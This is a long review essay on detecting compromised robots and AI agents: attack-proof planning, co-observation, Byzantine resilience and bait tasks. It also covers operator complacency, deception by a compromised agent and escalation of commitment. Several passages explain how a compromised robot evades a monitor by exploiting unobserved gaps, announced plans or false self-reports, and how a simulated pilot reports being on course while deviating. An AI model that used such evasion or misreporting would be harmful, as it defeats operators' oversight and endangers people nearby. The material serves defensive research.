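The remaining 2% show a limit of the theorem, which doesn't guarantee that a horizon-limiting announcement exists. If a compromised robot is beside a forbidden area and every other robot is far away, hiding the plan makes no difference. The planner would have to change the paths or add a fixed camera.

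Wardega and colleagues also simulated "bold" attackers, who make a forbidden deviation even if they might be noticed. The table shows how often the planner missed these deviations.

| Steps announced in advance | Planner uses self-reports only | Planner also uses sightings |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 16% |
| More than 25 | About 94% | About 64% |

Sightings helped in both cases, but far more when the robots knew little about the plan. The length of time a robot went unseen also mattered. Bold attackers succeeded less than 10% of the time if the robot was never out of sight for more than 15 steps, and about 70% of the time if the longest gap was 40 steps.

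### What the guarantee assumes

The planner has to be trustworthy because it sets the paths, collects the reports and decides whether they match. An attacker who controls the planner doesn't need to deceive it. Nita-Rotaru lists this single point of failure as the main drawback of central control.

The attacker may control several robots, but the theorem assumes that these robots have no information about each other and can't coordinate. Wardega and colleagues justify this by saying that the planner monitors the robots' normal messages and that someone would detect any other radio traffic in the building. This is plausible in a closed warehouse but much less so for drones in open country. If two compromised robots could coordinate, one could falsely report that the other was keeping to its plan.

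The assumption about certainty is the hardest to accept. The guarantee covers only an attacker who would give up a forbidden trip over a tiny chance of being noticed. Someone who wants to cause damage once and doesn't mind losing the robot has little reason to be so careful. Boston University's *Modeling physical masquerade attacks* (2025), a summary of the project, also stresses the difference between cautious and bold attackers. The only evidence on bold attackers is experimental, and the full method still missed 22% of forbidden deviations with 100 robots.

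The model also assumes that robots move in step, always know where they are and never lose a message. In a real warehouse, a robot that stops for a fallen box will miss its next sighting, and so will the honest robot that was due to meet it. The benchmark doesn't show how many false alarms such delays would cause. If compromised robots are rare, most missing sightings could easily have innocent causes, as most deviations did in the drone example.

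### The security cost of announcing plans

Announcing as much of the plan as possible reduces the number of messages and lets robots keep working when the network is slow. Each robot can also read the others' paths and prepare for a possible collision. The operator benefits from a filed route in the same way, but an attacker can use the same information to find out where nobody will be looking.

Wardega and colleagues tested an existing method that chooses announcements to help robots cope with delays. It revealed about 13 steps on average, and the planner missed about 37% of bold attackers' forbidden deviations, compared with less than 20% when it announced one step at a time.

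The planner can still commit to a full plan. In *HoLA Robots* the planner has a complete plan and checks every robot against it. Only the checker needs to know the plan to detect a deviation, but teammates need to know it to predict one another. A team can therefore record the full plan and give each member only the part it needs. The crew at pylon 30 has to know when the drone will pass, but other drones may not need the rest of its route.

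People probably need longer notice than robots do. A repair crew can't plan a climb if it learns the drone's position only one step ahead. The benchmark included no people, and it measured security and computing time rather than how much slower the work became, so a designer can't use it to decide how much secrecy is worth having. One option might be to give people the long plan through a channel that the robots can't read.

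### Closing the gaps between sightings

Another solution is to schedule sightings so close together that a compromised robot has no time to reach a forbidden area between them. The plan then needn't be secret. In *Enhancing Security in Multi-Robot Systems through Co-Observation Planning*, Yang and Tron (2024) used this method to extend attack-proof plans from grids to open space.

Suppose other robots should see a robot at point q₁ at time t₁ and at point q₂ at time t₂. If its top speed is v, it can visit a point q in between only if

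distance(q₁, q) + distance(q, q₂) ≤ v × (t₂ − t₁)

On a flat map, the points that satisfy this condition form an ellipse. The plan is secure if no ellipse overlaps a forbidden area.

A drone with a top speed of 10 metres per second can travel at most 100 metres between two sightings 10 seconds apart. If the sightings are 60 metres apart, the drone could visit a point 40 metres to the side of the midpoint and still arrive on time. If the second sighting comes after 8 seconds instead, it can stray only about 26 metres to the side, so it could not reach a substation 30 metres to the side.

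Frequent meetings interfere with other work. In a simulated mapping task with three robots, the secure plan left one corner of the area unexplored. One robot also had to visit an extra checkpoint, such as a security camera, because no secure plan existed without that visit.

Yang and Tron then added spare robots that travel between routes to provide the sightings, so that at least one robot on each route can follow the original path. The mapping task needed three spare robots, as the software found no solution with two. They also produced plans for groups of four and seven routes. Adding a second robot to every route always gives a solution, because the two can watch each other, but an attacker who takes over both defeats it. Yang and Tron considered only one attacker and left collision avoidance for later work.

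### Doing without a trusted planner

*Byzantine Resilience at Swarm Scale* (Wardega, von Hippel and colleagues, 2023) drops the central planner and considers compromised robots that may work together. Each honest robot compares other robots' messages with what it can see and with physical limits, such as how fast a target can move. If a message can't be true, the robot accuses the sender, and the accusation spreads through the group.

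An accusation proves only that the accuser or the accused is compromised, since a compromised robot can accuse anyone. The robots match accusers with those they accuse, forming as many separate pairs as possible, and ignore both robots' observations in each pair. The group can lose one honest observer for every compromised robot it ignores. In an example with seven robots, two of them compromised, the group ignored both compromised robots and two honest ones.

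In a simulation with 200 honest and 100 compromised robots, the honest robots had blocked all the compromised ones by about time step 400, and then tracked a moving target with almost no error. But the method assumes that honest robots never make a false accusation, which is hard to guarantee with real sensors.

*Safe Multi-Robot Collaboration With Uniform Exclusion Using Trust* (Kaminsky, Vékássy and colleagues, 2026) instead uses evidence that builds up over time. An anomaly detector on each robot produces a stream of trust values for the robot's incoming communication links, and a statistical test decides which links are safe to use. The user chooses the probability that the test will permanently exclude every compromised link, and the robot still learns quickly to trust the honest ones. The method doesn't need a limit on the number of compromised links. In simulations using trust values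 sampled from real hardware, it worked for groups of hundreds of robots.

A robot can still drive into someone even if others ignore its messages. To address this, *RoboRebound* adds two small trusted chips, costing about €3 each, to every robot. One sits between the sensors and the main computer, and the other between the computer and the motors. The chips certify what the computer received and what it commanded. Other robots replay this record to check that the correct software would have given the same commands.

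Robots have to keep passing these checks. If at most three robots could be compromised, each needs passes from four others, so that at least one comes from an honest robot. Without enough passes, the second chip puts the robot into a safe mode, which might be a simpler controller or a switch that cuts the motors. This limits how long an attacker can misuse a robot. Some warehouse robots move at 8 metres per second, though, and could do harm in a second or two. Gandhi and colleagues assume that the attacker can reprogram the main computer but can't tamper with the chips.

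### Testing teammates with bait

A hijacked drone could stay on course but send back old pictures of healthy insulators. Checking its route can't expose this, just as it couldn't expose the drone's failed camera in the earlier example, but giving the drone a task with a known answer might.

Wan, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *DASH*, simulated this approach in a surveillance team. Ground vehicles photograph possible targets, an AI agent classifies the pictures, and a human analyst helps when the agent is unsure. An attacker may take over a vehicle, plant a hidden flaw in the AI agent or manipulate the analyst. A command centre, which the simulation treats as trustworthy, mixes "bait tasks" with the ordinary work:

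- A vehicle has to photograph an object that the command centre has planted.
- The AI agent receives a simulated false detection, and the analyst checks its answer.
- The analyst receives an image whose correct classification the command centre already knows.

The command centre keeps a trust score for each member:

trust = (tasks that matched the consensus + 10) / (all tasks + 10) × e^(−0.001t)

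Here t is the time since the score was last reset. When trust falls below 0.3, the member gets a bait task. If it passes, its trust returns to 1. If it fails, the command centre reinstalls the vehicle's software, retrains the AI agent or replaces the analyst.

The trust score starts at 1 and changes slowly. If t increases by one with each task, as in the published pseudocode, a member that disagreed with the consensus every time would complete 23 tasks before its score fell below 0.3. Agreeing with the consensus doesn't prove that a member is honest, because the consensus can be wrong. The bait task is valuable because the command centre can check the result against a known answer.

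Wan and colleagues ran 100 simulations of 200 missions for each of four designs. In one set of tests, they made the members increasingly easy to compromise. The table shows mission success at the highest setting, where attacks succeeded 60% of the time against vehicles, 40% against the AI agent and 20% against the analyst.

| Design | Successful missions |
|---|---|
| Shared information, trust scores and bait tasks | More than 80% |
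| Shared information and trust scores, no bait | About 60% |
| Trust scores only | About 20% |
| No defence | About 10% |

Comparing the first two rows is the fairest test of bait, since most of the overall improvement comes from other parts of the system. Fewer members were also compromised when bait was used. The AI agent was compromised about 10% of the time with bait and 55% without it, and the analyst less than 2% of the time with bait and about 30% without it. Vehicles were still compromised about 65% of the time with bait, compared with nearly 100% without it.

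It isn't obvious why bait should reduce these rates so much. Both designs wait for trust to fall below 0.3, and the one without bait then starts repairs immediately. Bait should prevent needless repairs, which would help missions succeed, but that doesn't explain why fewer members stay compromised. Periodic tests of the analyst may account for part of the difference.

The results under the most frequent attacks are also uncertain. Wan and colleagues report mission success with bait as about 80% in the abstract, 70% in the results and 60% in the conclusion, all far above the undefended team's less than 10%. They report an extra operating cost of 20–30% in general and about 50% when members were easiest to compromise.

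The simulated attackers had fixed chances of success and didn't adapt to the bait. Wan and colleagues plan to test attackers who do, and to try the system with real vehicles and people, where honest mistakes will matter more. If compromised analysts are rare, a single failure will often be innocent, as with the drone that left its route. The simulated command centre replaces an analyst immediately, which therefore seems harsh. A second, unrelated bait task would be an easy way to check whether the first failure was innocent.

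Setting traps for colleagues may also damage their trust in the team, a question Wan and colleagues leave for later work. A command centre could tell analysts from the start that some images are tests without saying which ones. The analysts would then know the rule they work under, and an attacker still couldn't tell which images were tests.

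## How do people react when a machine keeps or breaks its commitments?

Most of the checks described so far depend on a person. Software can flag a drone that has left its route, but an operator usually has to interpret the alert and act. If she has come to rely on the drone, she may not be paying attention. She may also feel some obligation towards it, as people do towards colleagues, and put up with its mistakes for longer.

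### A synthetic pilot that fails on cue

Some of the most relevant evidence comes from three experiments with a simulated reconnaissance aircraft and its crew of three, which Demir, McNeese and Cooke (2019) summarise in *The Evolution of Human-Autonomy Teams in Remotely Piloted Aircraft Systems Operations*. The navigator plans the route and sends details of each waypoint to the pilot, who flies the aircraft. The photographer agrees a height and speed with the pilot, photographs the target and tells the others whether the picture is good. They communicate only by text message, and each mission lasts 40 minutes.

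In the first experiment, all 20 teams had a human pilot, but in half of them the other two members believed the pilot was a computer program. These teams liked the pilot more, found the work less demanding and offered the pilot more suggestions. They also communicated less while planning and handled targets less efficiently.

In the second experiment, the pilot was a real program on ten teams, an ordinary participant on ten, and an experimenter on another ten. The experimenter followed a script for requesting and passing on information at the right time, and those teams did best. Cooke (2019), in *Human-Autonomy Teaming*, reports that the other two groups had similar overall scores, but the program's teams handled targets less efficiently and got worse at it over time.

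The third experiment tested what people do when the pilot fails. A trained experimenter in another room played the program, imitated its limited vocabulary and made mistakes at set points over ten missions. Lematta (2019), in *Exploratory Team Cognition and Resilience in Human Agent Teaming*, describes three kinds of failure:

- In an automation failure, the pilot or photographer lost some of the information on their display. A teammate had to supply it.
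- In an autonomy failure, the pilot misunderstood the waypoint information or flew on before the photographer had taken the picture. The others had to repeat the information or send the pilot back.
- In the cyber-attack, the pilot flew into enemy territory while claiming otherwise. The others had to contact an intelligence officer, played by another experimenter.

The cyber-attack resembles the hijacked drone that reports positions along its filed route. It was also the failure that teams handled worst, according to Cooke's figures for 22 teams. (Demir and colleagues count 20.)

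| Failure | When it happened | Share overcome |
|---|---|---|
| Automation | Once in each of missions 2 to 10 | 65% |
| Autonomy | Once in each of missions 2 to 10 | 64% |
| Cyber-attack | Once, late in mission 10 | 41% |

Each team faced only one attack, so 41% means that nine teams overcame it. The other two figures are presumably averages over repeated failures. Some of the other teams may have realised that something was wrong but not contacted the intelligence officer in time.

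The comparison isn't entirely fair to the teams, because the attack came during the hardest mission and they had no earlier attack to learn from. But they had already seen the pilot make nine mistakes, so when the aircraft headed the wrong way, they had good reason to assume that the pilot had misunderstood again. Repeating the waypoint would have been sensible in that case, but useless against an attacker. This may explain part of the difference, although Cooke's figures don't show what the teams believed.

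Over the ten missions, teams got better at overcoming automation failures but worse at overcoming autonomy failures. Their trust in the pilot also fell, whether they were performing well or badly. That seems reasonable with an unreliable pilot, but it evidently didn't make people better at correcting the pilot's mistakes. Cooke suggests that responses to autonomy failures may depend more on attitudes and trust, while automation failures mainly require coordination.

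Demir and colleagues describe two teams from the final mission. One sent more messages during every failure and overcame all three. The other overcame only the display failure. Its navigator didn't help deal with the pilot's misunderstanding, and its photographer either failed to anticipate what the others needed during the attack or didn't notice it.

Lematta looked for a more general pattern in 19 of the teams. The best group overcame an average of 1.8 failures per mission and the weakest 1.1, but the researchers had sorted the teams partly by this number. Lematta also counted messages that were new to the team and not part of routine work at a target. The best group averaged 46 per mission, the middle group 22 and the weakest 36. Trying new ways of communicating may help a team deal with surprises, but the weakest teams did more of it than the middle ones.

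### Predictable messages and predictable flight

Demir and colleagues also measured how repetitive each team's communication was, and their results might seem to count against predictable teammates. For each minute of a mission, they recorded which members had sent a message. They then looked for pairs of moments at which the pattern recurred, and for longer sequences that repeated. On a plot of these recurrences, a repeated sequence appears as a diagonal line. The measure, called determinism, is the share of recurrence points that lie on such lines:

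DET = Σ l × P(l), for lines of at least the minimum length / Σ l × P(l), for all lengths

Here l is the length of a line and P(l) is how common lines of that length are. If 46 out of 100 recurrence points lie on diagonal lines, determinism is 46%. Determinism ranges from 0% for a team whose pattern of messages never repeats to 100% for one whose pattern repeats perfectly.

In the first experiment, one team that knew its pilot was human scored 46%, and one that believed its pilot was a program scored 77.6%. These scores are from two example teams, both of which performed well, and are not group averages. The evidence against repetitive communication comes from the wider comparisons, in which more predictable communication had a more negative relationship with efficiency at targets among teams that believed they had a synthetic pilot. In the second experiment, Demir and colleagues describe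 the program's teams as rigid, the ordinary human teams as unstable, and the experimenter's teams, which did best, as in between.

The rigid teams probably did worse because the program didn't send teammates information before they asked for it. It could request information it needed, but it couldn't anticipate what its teammates needed or when. Its teammates also began waiting for requests instead of sending information early. Demir and colleagues call this influence of one member on the others "entrainment". A team with this habit can get through a routine target, but if something changes, members may not mention it until someone asks.

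Some of the repetition was just silence. In one of the program's teams, determinism tended to be high when all three members had stopped writing. Silence is easy to predict, but it doesn't help a navigator work out where the aircraft is going.

How predictably a team communicates can therefore differ from how predictably it acts. A pilot could follow the agreed route exactly while the crew's messages varied with the weather and the targets. During the cyber-attack, by contrast, the pilot kept giving appropriate feedback while flying into the wrong area. The determinism scores measure when people wrote, not how well they could predict the aircraft's path, so they are not evidence against filing a route.

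Some regularity in communication seems to help. When an experimenter played the pilot from a script, teammates could depend on the pilot to ask the right questions at the right time. According to Cooke, these teams communicated more predictably on average than the ordinary human teams, and they performed better.

### Steady machines and inattentive people

An operator can also miss a failure because she has stopped checking. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, tested this with 40 people on a simple flight simulator. Participants steered and managed the fuel by hand while automation monitored the aircraft's systems for faults, and they had to catch any fault it missed. After about 20 minutes, people whose automation had constant reliability were substantially worse at catching these faults than people whose automation alternated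 between high and low reliability.

Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992), in *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance*, give more detail about what seems to be the first of the two experiments in that paper. The 24 participants completed twelve ten-minute blocks over four sessions, with 16 faults in each block. The automation caught 14 of the faults (87.5%) at high reliability and nine (56.25%) at low reliability. After the fourth block, people with variable automation were catching more than 80% of the faults the automation missed, while detection in the constant group stayed low. The experimenters switched the automation off without warning for the last two blocks. The constant group then improved but didn't catch up with the variable group.

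It made no significant difference whether the constant reliability was high or low. Participants whose automation missed seven faults in every block did no better than those whose automation missed two, so earned trust alone doesn't explain why they relied on it. Parasuraman and colleagues borrow an explanation from the psychologist Ellen Langer, who argued that people can form a fixed view of a device when they first meet it and keep that view if nothing seems to change. She called this a "premature cognitive commitment". However, each group had so few people that the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect of the reliability level.

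In the 1993 paper's second test, people who had nothing to do except monitor caught the faults the machine missed very efficiently, whether or not its reliability varied. Having other work therefore seems to be an important part of the problem. A later review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), also found that complacency occurs when manual tasks compete with the automated one for attention. It affects experts as well as beginners, and simple practice doesn't cure it. Moving the display doesn't seem to cure it either, since people still missed failures when researchers placed the monitoring task in the middle of the screen, on top of the steering task.

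A drone that keeps to its route flight after flight could easily have the same effect on an operator who is also scheduling repair crews. Conformance monitoring doesn't fully solve this, because she may come to rely on the monitor instead. This is very close to the situation in the experiment, where the automation was a monitor whose green "OK" light stayed on when it missed a fault.

Making a highly reliable monitor less reliable on purpose would be a mistake, even though person and machine together did better in the experiment when the automation's reliability varied. If variable automation catches an average of 11.5 faults out of 16 and the person catches 80% of the other 4.5, together they catch 15.1. With constant automation that catches 14, the person would need to catch 55% of the remaining two to do as well. But automation that caught 99% of faults would catch 15.8 out of 16 with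 no help. Parasuraman and colleagues were more worried about what happens when such a system fails completely and the person watching it has stopped paying attention.

Varying the operator's task seems better than varying the machine's reliability. The operator could occasionally fly part of a route by hand or receive test alerts. Wan and colleagues simulated bait tasks designed to detect compromise, and these might also keep an analyst alert.

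*Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation* (Wickens, Clegg and colleagues) distinguishes two ways an aid can fail for the first time after a long run of correct performance. It can give no advice when it should, which exposes complacency, or it can give wrong advice, which people may follow because of automation bias. A conformance monitor that fails to detect a drifting drone is an example of the first kind of failure, and a synthetic pilot that falsely reports being on course is an example of the second. More frequent checks might help with both, but in the second case the operator also needs a source of information other than the pilot.

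People have similar trouble with newer AI systems. AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* describes tests, including in healthcare, in which AI help improved results in some situations and worsened them in others. Experts often struggled to recognise the AI's mistakes and recover from them.

### Recognising a compromised teammate

Recognising a takeover is harder than noticing a mistake, because the person also has to suspect that someone caused it. Recent studies have begun to test this with AI assistants. *Learning to Lie* (2025) found that attacks on an AI assistant can damage the human-AI team it belongs to. A compromised assistant could exploit people's automation bias. In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) studied how susceptible 303 people were to "agent-mediated deception", in which an attacker uses a compromised language-model agent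 against the person it is supposed to help. They argue that growing trust in these agents, in fields such as software development and healthcare, gives attackers a new opportunity.

An attacker can benefit from an assistant's poor record as well as a good one. If the assistant often misunderstands instructions, its ordinary mistakes can hide an attack, because the user will usually be right to treat a strange answer as another misunderstanding. If the assistant is almost always right, the user may not check the answer at all.

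People who protect themselves by doubting everything lose much of the benefit of having a teammate. A declared plan lets them be suspicious more selectively. In the aircraft experiment, the navigator's route provided a standard that didn't depend on how honest or competent the pilot seemed. A crew with an independent position report could have raised the alarm about any departure from the route without first deciding whether the pilot was confused or compromised.

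Another program might help to alert the operator. In recent tests, language models identified a teammate's malicious behaviour as it happened, without task-specific information. Simple rules of thumb could not easily do this. However, the operator could become complacent about the second program too.

### Feeling bound to a robot

People may also respond to a machine as though they owed it something. Michael and Salice (2016), in *The Sense of Commitment in Human–Robot Interaction*, distinguish this feeling from commitment in the strict sense, which requires one party to give an assurance and the other to acknowledge it. For example, two colleagues who have smoked together every afternoon for years may each feel they owe the other an explanation if they don't turn up, even if they never agreed to meet.

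On Michael and Salice's account, a sense of commitment can arise when one party needs another's contribution to reach a goal. The second party feels committed to the extent that she is motivated by her belief that the first expects her contribution. She needn't believe she has any obligation. They give the example of a man who picks up a ball while tidying and sees his dog run over, ready to play. He may feel he ought to throw it, although he would deny having promised the dog anything.

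This lets them avoid the objection that robots can't really commit. A person might deny owing a robot anything and still act as if she owed it something. She can also feel that the robot is committed to her, and expect it to do its part because she needs it to. An operator could easily have one feeling without the other, relying on the drone to come back but feeling free to abandon the flight herself.

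Székely and Michael, in *Investing in Commitment*, tested whether a partner's effort makes people feel committed. Participants played a version of the game *Snake* in which they steered left and right and a partner steered up and down. The apples they had to collect appeared more and more slowly, so each round grew duller, and the participant chose when to end it. Before each round, the partner seemed to solve an easy or a difficult captcha, a puzzle that involves reading distorted characters. The partner was in fact always an algorithm.

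In *The Perception of a Robot Partner's Effort Elicits a Sense of Commitment*, Székely, Powell and colleagues repeated the game but told participants that their partner was iCub, a humanoid robot in Italy. The table shows how long people continued, as the average of each person's median time. Each row comes from a separate group of 26 people.

| Who appeared to solve the captcha | After a difficult captcha | After an easy captcha |
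|---|---|---|
| A person they had met | 85.5 seconds | 78.3 seconds |
| A partner they knew was an algorithm | 99.1 seconds | 98.1 seconds |
| The participants themselves | 82.7 seconds | 85.3 seconds |
| A humanoid robot | 83.5 seconds | 74.0 seconds |

People continued for about 13% longer when they believed that a robot had worked harder. The effect was statistically significant, as it was with a supposed human partner. It disappeared when participants knew that the partner was an algorithm or when they had solved the captchas themselves. This last result suggests that people weren't just trying to avoid wasting earlier effort.

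However, people who knew that their partner was an algorithm played for longer overall than any other group, though the partner's apparent effort no longer mattered. The robot and algorithm results also come from separate experiments in different countries, so the comparison is weaker than if one experiment had tested both partners.

The robot study has other limits. Participants saw iCub only in two short videos and never worked with it. Székely and colleagues excluded six more people who hadn't finished enough rounds within an hour, and these may have been among the most persistent players. The robot's effort was also simulated, using a timed animation in which stars appeared as the captcha was "solved". A working robot that used such a display would misreport its own condition, giving an operator less reason to believe its other signals.

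Coordination seems to be a less certain way to create a sense of commitment. In *Spatiotemporal Coordination Supports a Sense of Commitment in Human-Robot Interaction*, Vignolo, Sciutti and colleagues showed 240 online participants videos of a man and an iCub robot putting toys into a box. In one version the man passed each toy to the robot, and in the other they worked separately. Participants imagined themselves in the man's place. On a five-point scale of how long they would keep helping, they averaged 3.36 for the coordinated version and 3.07 for the other, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. There were also no significant differences in how long they would wait for the robot to recalibrate or whether they would ignore a ringing phone.

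Despite the title, the main test didn't support the hypothesis. In exploratory analyses, people who thought the pair were better coordinated also said they would help and wait for longer, but perceived coordination explained only about 5% or 6% of the variation in those answers. People who already liked the robot may have rated everything about it more favourably. Coordination also seemed to increase willingness to keep helping among people who had felt at least slightly close to the robot beforehand, but not among those who had felt least close. A new experiment would be needed to confirm this difference.

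### How much patience is useful?

Powell and Michael, in *Feeling committed to a robot*, argue that designers should try to create a sense of commitment because people can disengage both when a machine works badly and when it works very well. If a shop robot looks for a sweater on the wrong shelf and needs time to search again, the customer may get impatient and leave. People may also think that a robot has broken down when it is only recalibrating. A driver using advanced cruise control, meanwhile, may start to daydream because the system works so well. Powell and Michael suggest that a sense of commitment could make the customer more patient and the driver more alert.

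The evidence that commitment makes people patient with robots is stronger than the evidence that it keeps them alert. In the snake game, people continued with a dull task, which is at least related to waiting for a slow robot, but the game didn't test whether they noticed faults. A person could keep monitoring a drone out of loyalty and still miss it leaving its route. Powell and Michael knew of no research that had directly examined disengagement from robots that work too well.

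Powell and Michael also acknowledge that a sense of commitment could be dangerous. In one study they cite, people were more willing to throw books into a bin when the robot asking them was physically present than when it appeared by video. In another, people followed a robot during a fire evacuation although they had just seen it make navigation errors. These results show that people sometimes go along with a robot when they have good reason to question it, though they don't show that a sense of commitment was the cause. Powell and Michael warn that such compliance could be especially serious in rescue or military work.

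Patience can also make operators slower to recognise a fault, because a machine that is recalibrating may look the same as a broken one. Suppose, for illustration, that 5% of a drone's unexplained pauses come from faults and the rest are recalibrations, and that 90% of the ongoing recalibrations finish every two minutes. Out of 1,000 pauses, 950 are recalibrations and 50 are faults. After two minutes, 95 recalibrations and all 50 faults remain, so the probability of a fault has risen from 5% to 34%. After four minutes it is about 84%. Waiting for two minutes is sensible, but if the drone is still paused after ten, it is probably broken.

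The drone could make this easier by announcing how long it expects to need. If it says "Recalibrating, up to two minutes", the operator has a reason to be patient and knows when to stop waiting. In the tidying study, participants read that recalibration could take anywhere from a few seconds to ten minutes, a range so wide that even a careful person would have trouble telling whether the robot was slow or stuck.

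What the person feels committed to doing also matters. Michael and Salice's definition concerns a particular contribution, which could be checking the machine. An operator might promise her crew to compare the drone's position with its route at every pylon, and keeping that promise would help her find a fault. But feeling that she mustn't give up on the drone could keep her from acting on the fault, particularly if the drone seems to be trying hard.

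## What goes wrong with commitment in human teams?

An operator who can't bring herself to give up on a faulty drone has a problem that predates robots. People put more money into failing projects and carry on with plans after conditions have changed. They keep quiet about doubts once their group seems to have decided, and drop commitments without telling the colleagues who rely on them. Adding a machine to the team doesn't remove any of these problems, and recent experiments have found some of the same behaviour in language models.

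### Putting more into a failing project

Escalation of commitment means putting more into a failing course of action because of what has already gone into it. The best-known demonstration is *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy* (Staw, 1976), in which 240 business students played an executive at a company with falling profits. Some students chose which of two divisions would get $10 million for research and development, while others learned that another executive had already chosen. Everyone then read five years of results showing that the funded division had either recovered or declined further, and divided another $20 million between the two.

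Students gave the most money to failing divisions that they had chosen themselves. Staw attributed this to self-justification, since abandoning the division would mean admitting a mistake, while further investment might still prove the first decision right. *The Escalation of Commitment To a Course of Action* (Staw, 1981) described how this can become a cycle, because someone who has suffered a setback can often try to recover the loss by committing even more.

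*A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (Dhanda, Ziano and colleagues, 2025) repeated the experiment online with 400 people and reproduced only part of the original result. People again gave more to a division they had chosen themselves, about $2 million more on average. But they gave less to a division that had declined, and failure didn't widen the gap between those who had chosen it and those who hadn't. People whose own choice had failed gave it only $8.4 million of the $20 million and sent the rest to the other division.

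Białek and colleagues (2021), in *Escalation of commitment is independent of numeracy and cognitive reflection*, found no escalation among 365 people, who invested more in the more promising projects. Dhanda and colleagues suggest that translating the materials into Polish may have affected the result.

The simpler claim that past spending matters has better support. *The Reciprocal Relationships Between Escalation, Anger, and Confidence in Investment Decisions* cites a review of over 160 studies as strong evidence that people escalate more when they have already spent more money or time. Why they do so is less clear. *Cleaning Up the Big Muddy* (Sleesman, Conlon and colleagues, 2012) compared competing explanations in a meta-analysis, a statistical summary of many studies.

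People may invest more in a course they chose because they prefer it, rather than because they need to justify their choice. Suppose everyone who prefers a division gives it $12 million and everyone else gives it $6 million. If all the people who chose the division prefer it, but only half of those who inherited it do, the choosers will give $12 million on average and the inheritors $9 million, even without self-justification. Schulz-Hardt, Thurow-Kröning and Frey (2009), in *Preference-based escalation*, found this pattern in two experiments. People who preferred the chosen course reinvested about as much whether or not they had made the choice themselves, and responsibility had no effect beyond that of preference.

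Both groups and individuals escalate, as *Exploring the determinants of reinvestment decisions* notes, but experiments comparing them have given mixed results on which escalate more. A group might escalate less because it has more people who could recognise a failure, and because its members share responsibility for the first decision. But if most of them already favour carrying on, discussion may only make them more confident.

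#### When persistence makes sense

Giving up too early is also a mistake. Suppose a company has spent $90,000 on a repair that will be worth only $60,000, and needs another $10,000 to finish it. The repair was a bad idea, but finishing it now gains $50,000.

Cases in which nobody knows whether more money will help are harder to judge. A 30% chance of earning $100,000 is worth $30,000 on average, so it justifies spending another $20,000. The money will be lost seven times out of ten, and anyone who looks back at those failures could easily call them escalation. Staw's task is somewhat ambiguous in this way, because a division's past profits don't determine how well it would use more research money. Most escalation experiments also use hypothetical scenarios, so participants lose nothing if they decide badly.

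People who deal with uncertain ventures for a living may handle them better. In oil-drilling scenarios, geologists became less willing to pay for another well as the number of dry wells rose.

#### Stopping rules and new decision-makers

In an early experiment, people escalated their commitment less if they set a minimum target in advance, if others would judge their decision process rather than the outcome, or if failure was less threatening to them. In 2021, Schulz-Hardt and others tried to replicate the benefit of judging the process, and FORRT's *Deescalation strategies*, an entry in a catalogue of replication attempts, records that the replication failed. The entry lists no attempt to replicate the effect of a preset target, the remedy most like a release condition.

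Another remedy is to give the later decision to someone who didn't make the first one. Dunegan, Barton and Duchon, in *An Empirical Test of Staw and Ross Prescriptions*, tested this in a working organisation and found support for it under some conditions. FORRT's *Knee-deep in the big muddy* lists a 2022 replication on changing who is responsible, which had mixed results. If preference drives escalation, a newcomer will help only if she doesn't already favour the project.

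Banks provide some of the most useful evidence because real money was at stake. In *Banking on Commitment*, McNamara, Moon and Bromiley (2002) found that closer monitoring and a change of decision-maker both reduced escalation in commercial lending. However, some lenders avoided this scrutiny by not downgrading risky borrowers, and then committed more to them. A stopping rule should therefore depend on a measurement outside the control of the person it would stop. If a drone programme ends when too many inspections fail, its manager shouldn't decide what counts as a failed inspection.

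### Flying on after conditions change

Pilots sometimes continue a flight despite signs that another course would be safer. *A Systematic Review of Multilevel Influenced Risk-Taking*, which covers helicopters and small aeroplanes, calls this plan continuation bias and links it to the internal pressure to reach the destination. Escalation can also contribute, but a pilot may continue without thinking about the fuel and time already spent. Her plan was sensible when she made it, and the weather may worsen so gradually that there is no obvious moment to reconsider.

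The review found four strong and two moderate studies that connected personal factors with pressing on. In one, pilots who had flown into cloud or poor visibility under visual flight rules scored lowest on a test of judgement. Those pilots reported their own histories, and the study could not include pilots who had died in such conditions. In another, even pilots who were good at using cues flew on as the weather got worse in a decision-making scenario. Teaching pilots to notice bad weather may therefore not be enough to make them turn back.

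Crews with two pilots also continue approaches they should abandon. *The Influence of Visibility on the Opportunity to Perform Flight Operations* describes a Boeing 737 that landed in fog at Katowice, Poland, in 2009. Visibility along the runway was 350 metres, but the crew's type of approach normally requires at least 550. The aircraft turned left just before landing. At about 9 metres above the ground, the first officer told the pilot to fly right, but the left and nose wheels still ran off the runway for 373 metres before the aircraft returned to it. Investigators attributed the accident to the crew continuing the approach.

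#### The trouble with counting accidents

Counting the accidents in which a crew carried on is a poor measure of this problem, because it leaves out the crews who carried on and landed safely. Suppose, for illustration, that 1,000 crews meet doubtful weather near their destination, 900 continue and 100 divert, and three of those who continue have an accident. An investigator who looked only at the accident files could blame plan continuation every time, even though 897 other crews also continued and landed safely.

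To decide whether continuing was an error, the investigator would need to compare the 1 in 300 risk of continuing with the risk and cost of diverting. She would also need to know whether the three crews had warnings that the others didn't. Someone who knows about the crash will find any such warnings much easier to pick out than the crew did.

A limit set beforehand is a fairer way to judge a decision than its outcome. The Katowice crew had less than the normally required visibility whether or not the landing went well, so we can call their decision an error without relying on hindsight. But the limit evidently didn't stop the pilots, who had to apply it to themselves when they most wanted to land.

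Airlines also train crew members to challenge each other, using routines such as "verbalize, verify, monitor". The first officer at Katowice did speak up about the aircraft's direction, but correcting how a colleague carries out a plan is easier than questioning the plan, and crews need to practise both. Accident reports can't show how well such training works, because they leave out crews that avoided an accident by discussing a bad landing and abandoning it.

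### Agreeing too soon

A crew member who has doubts may keep them to herself because everyone else seems sure. The psychologist Irving Janis popularised the term "groupthink" in 1972 to explain disasters such as the failed Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba. He argued that a close-knit group starts to value agreement over accuracy when it is isolated, under stress and led by someone with a known preference. Members censor their own doubts and take one another's silence for consent.

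Janis built this theory from cases he already knew had ended badly, so hindsight is a problem here too. Experiments have given the full theory only weak support. Close-knit groups don't reliably make worse decisions, though a leader who states a preference early can narrow the discussion.

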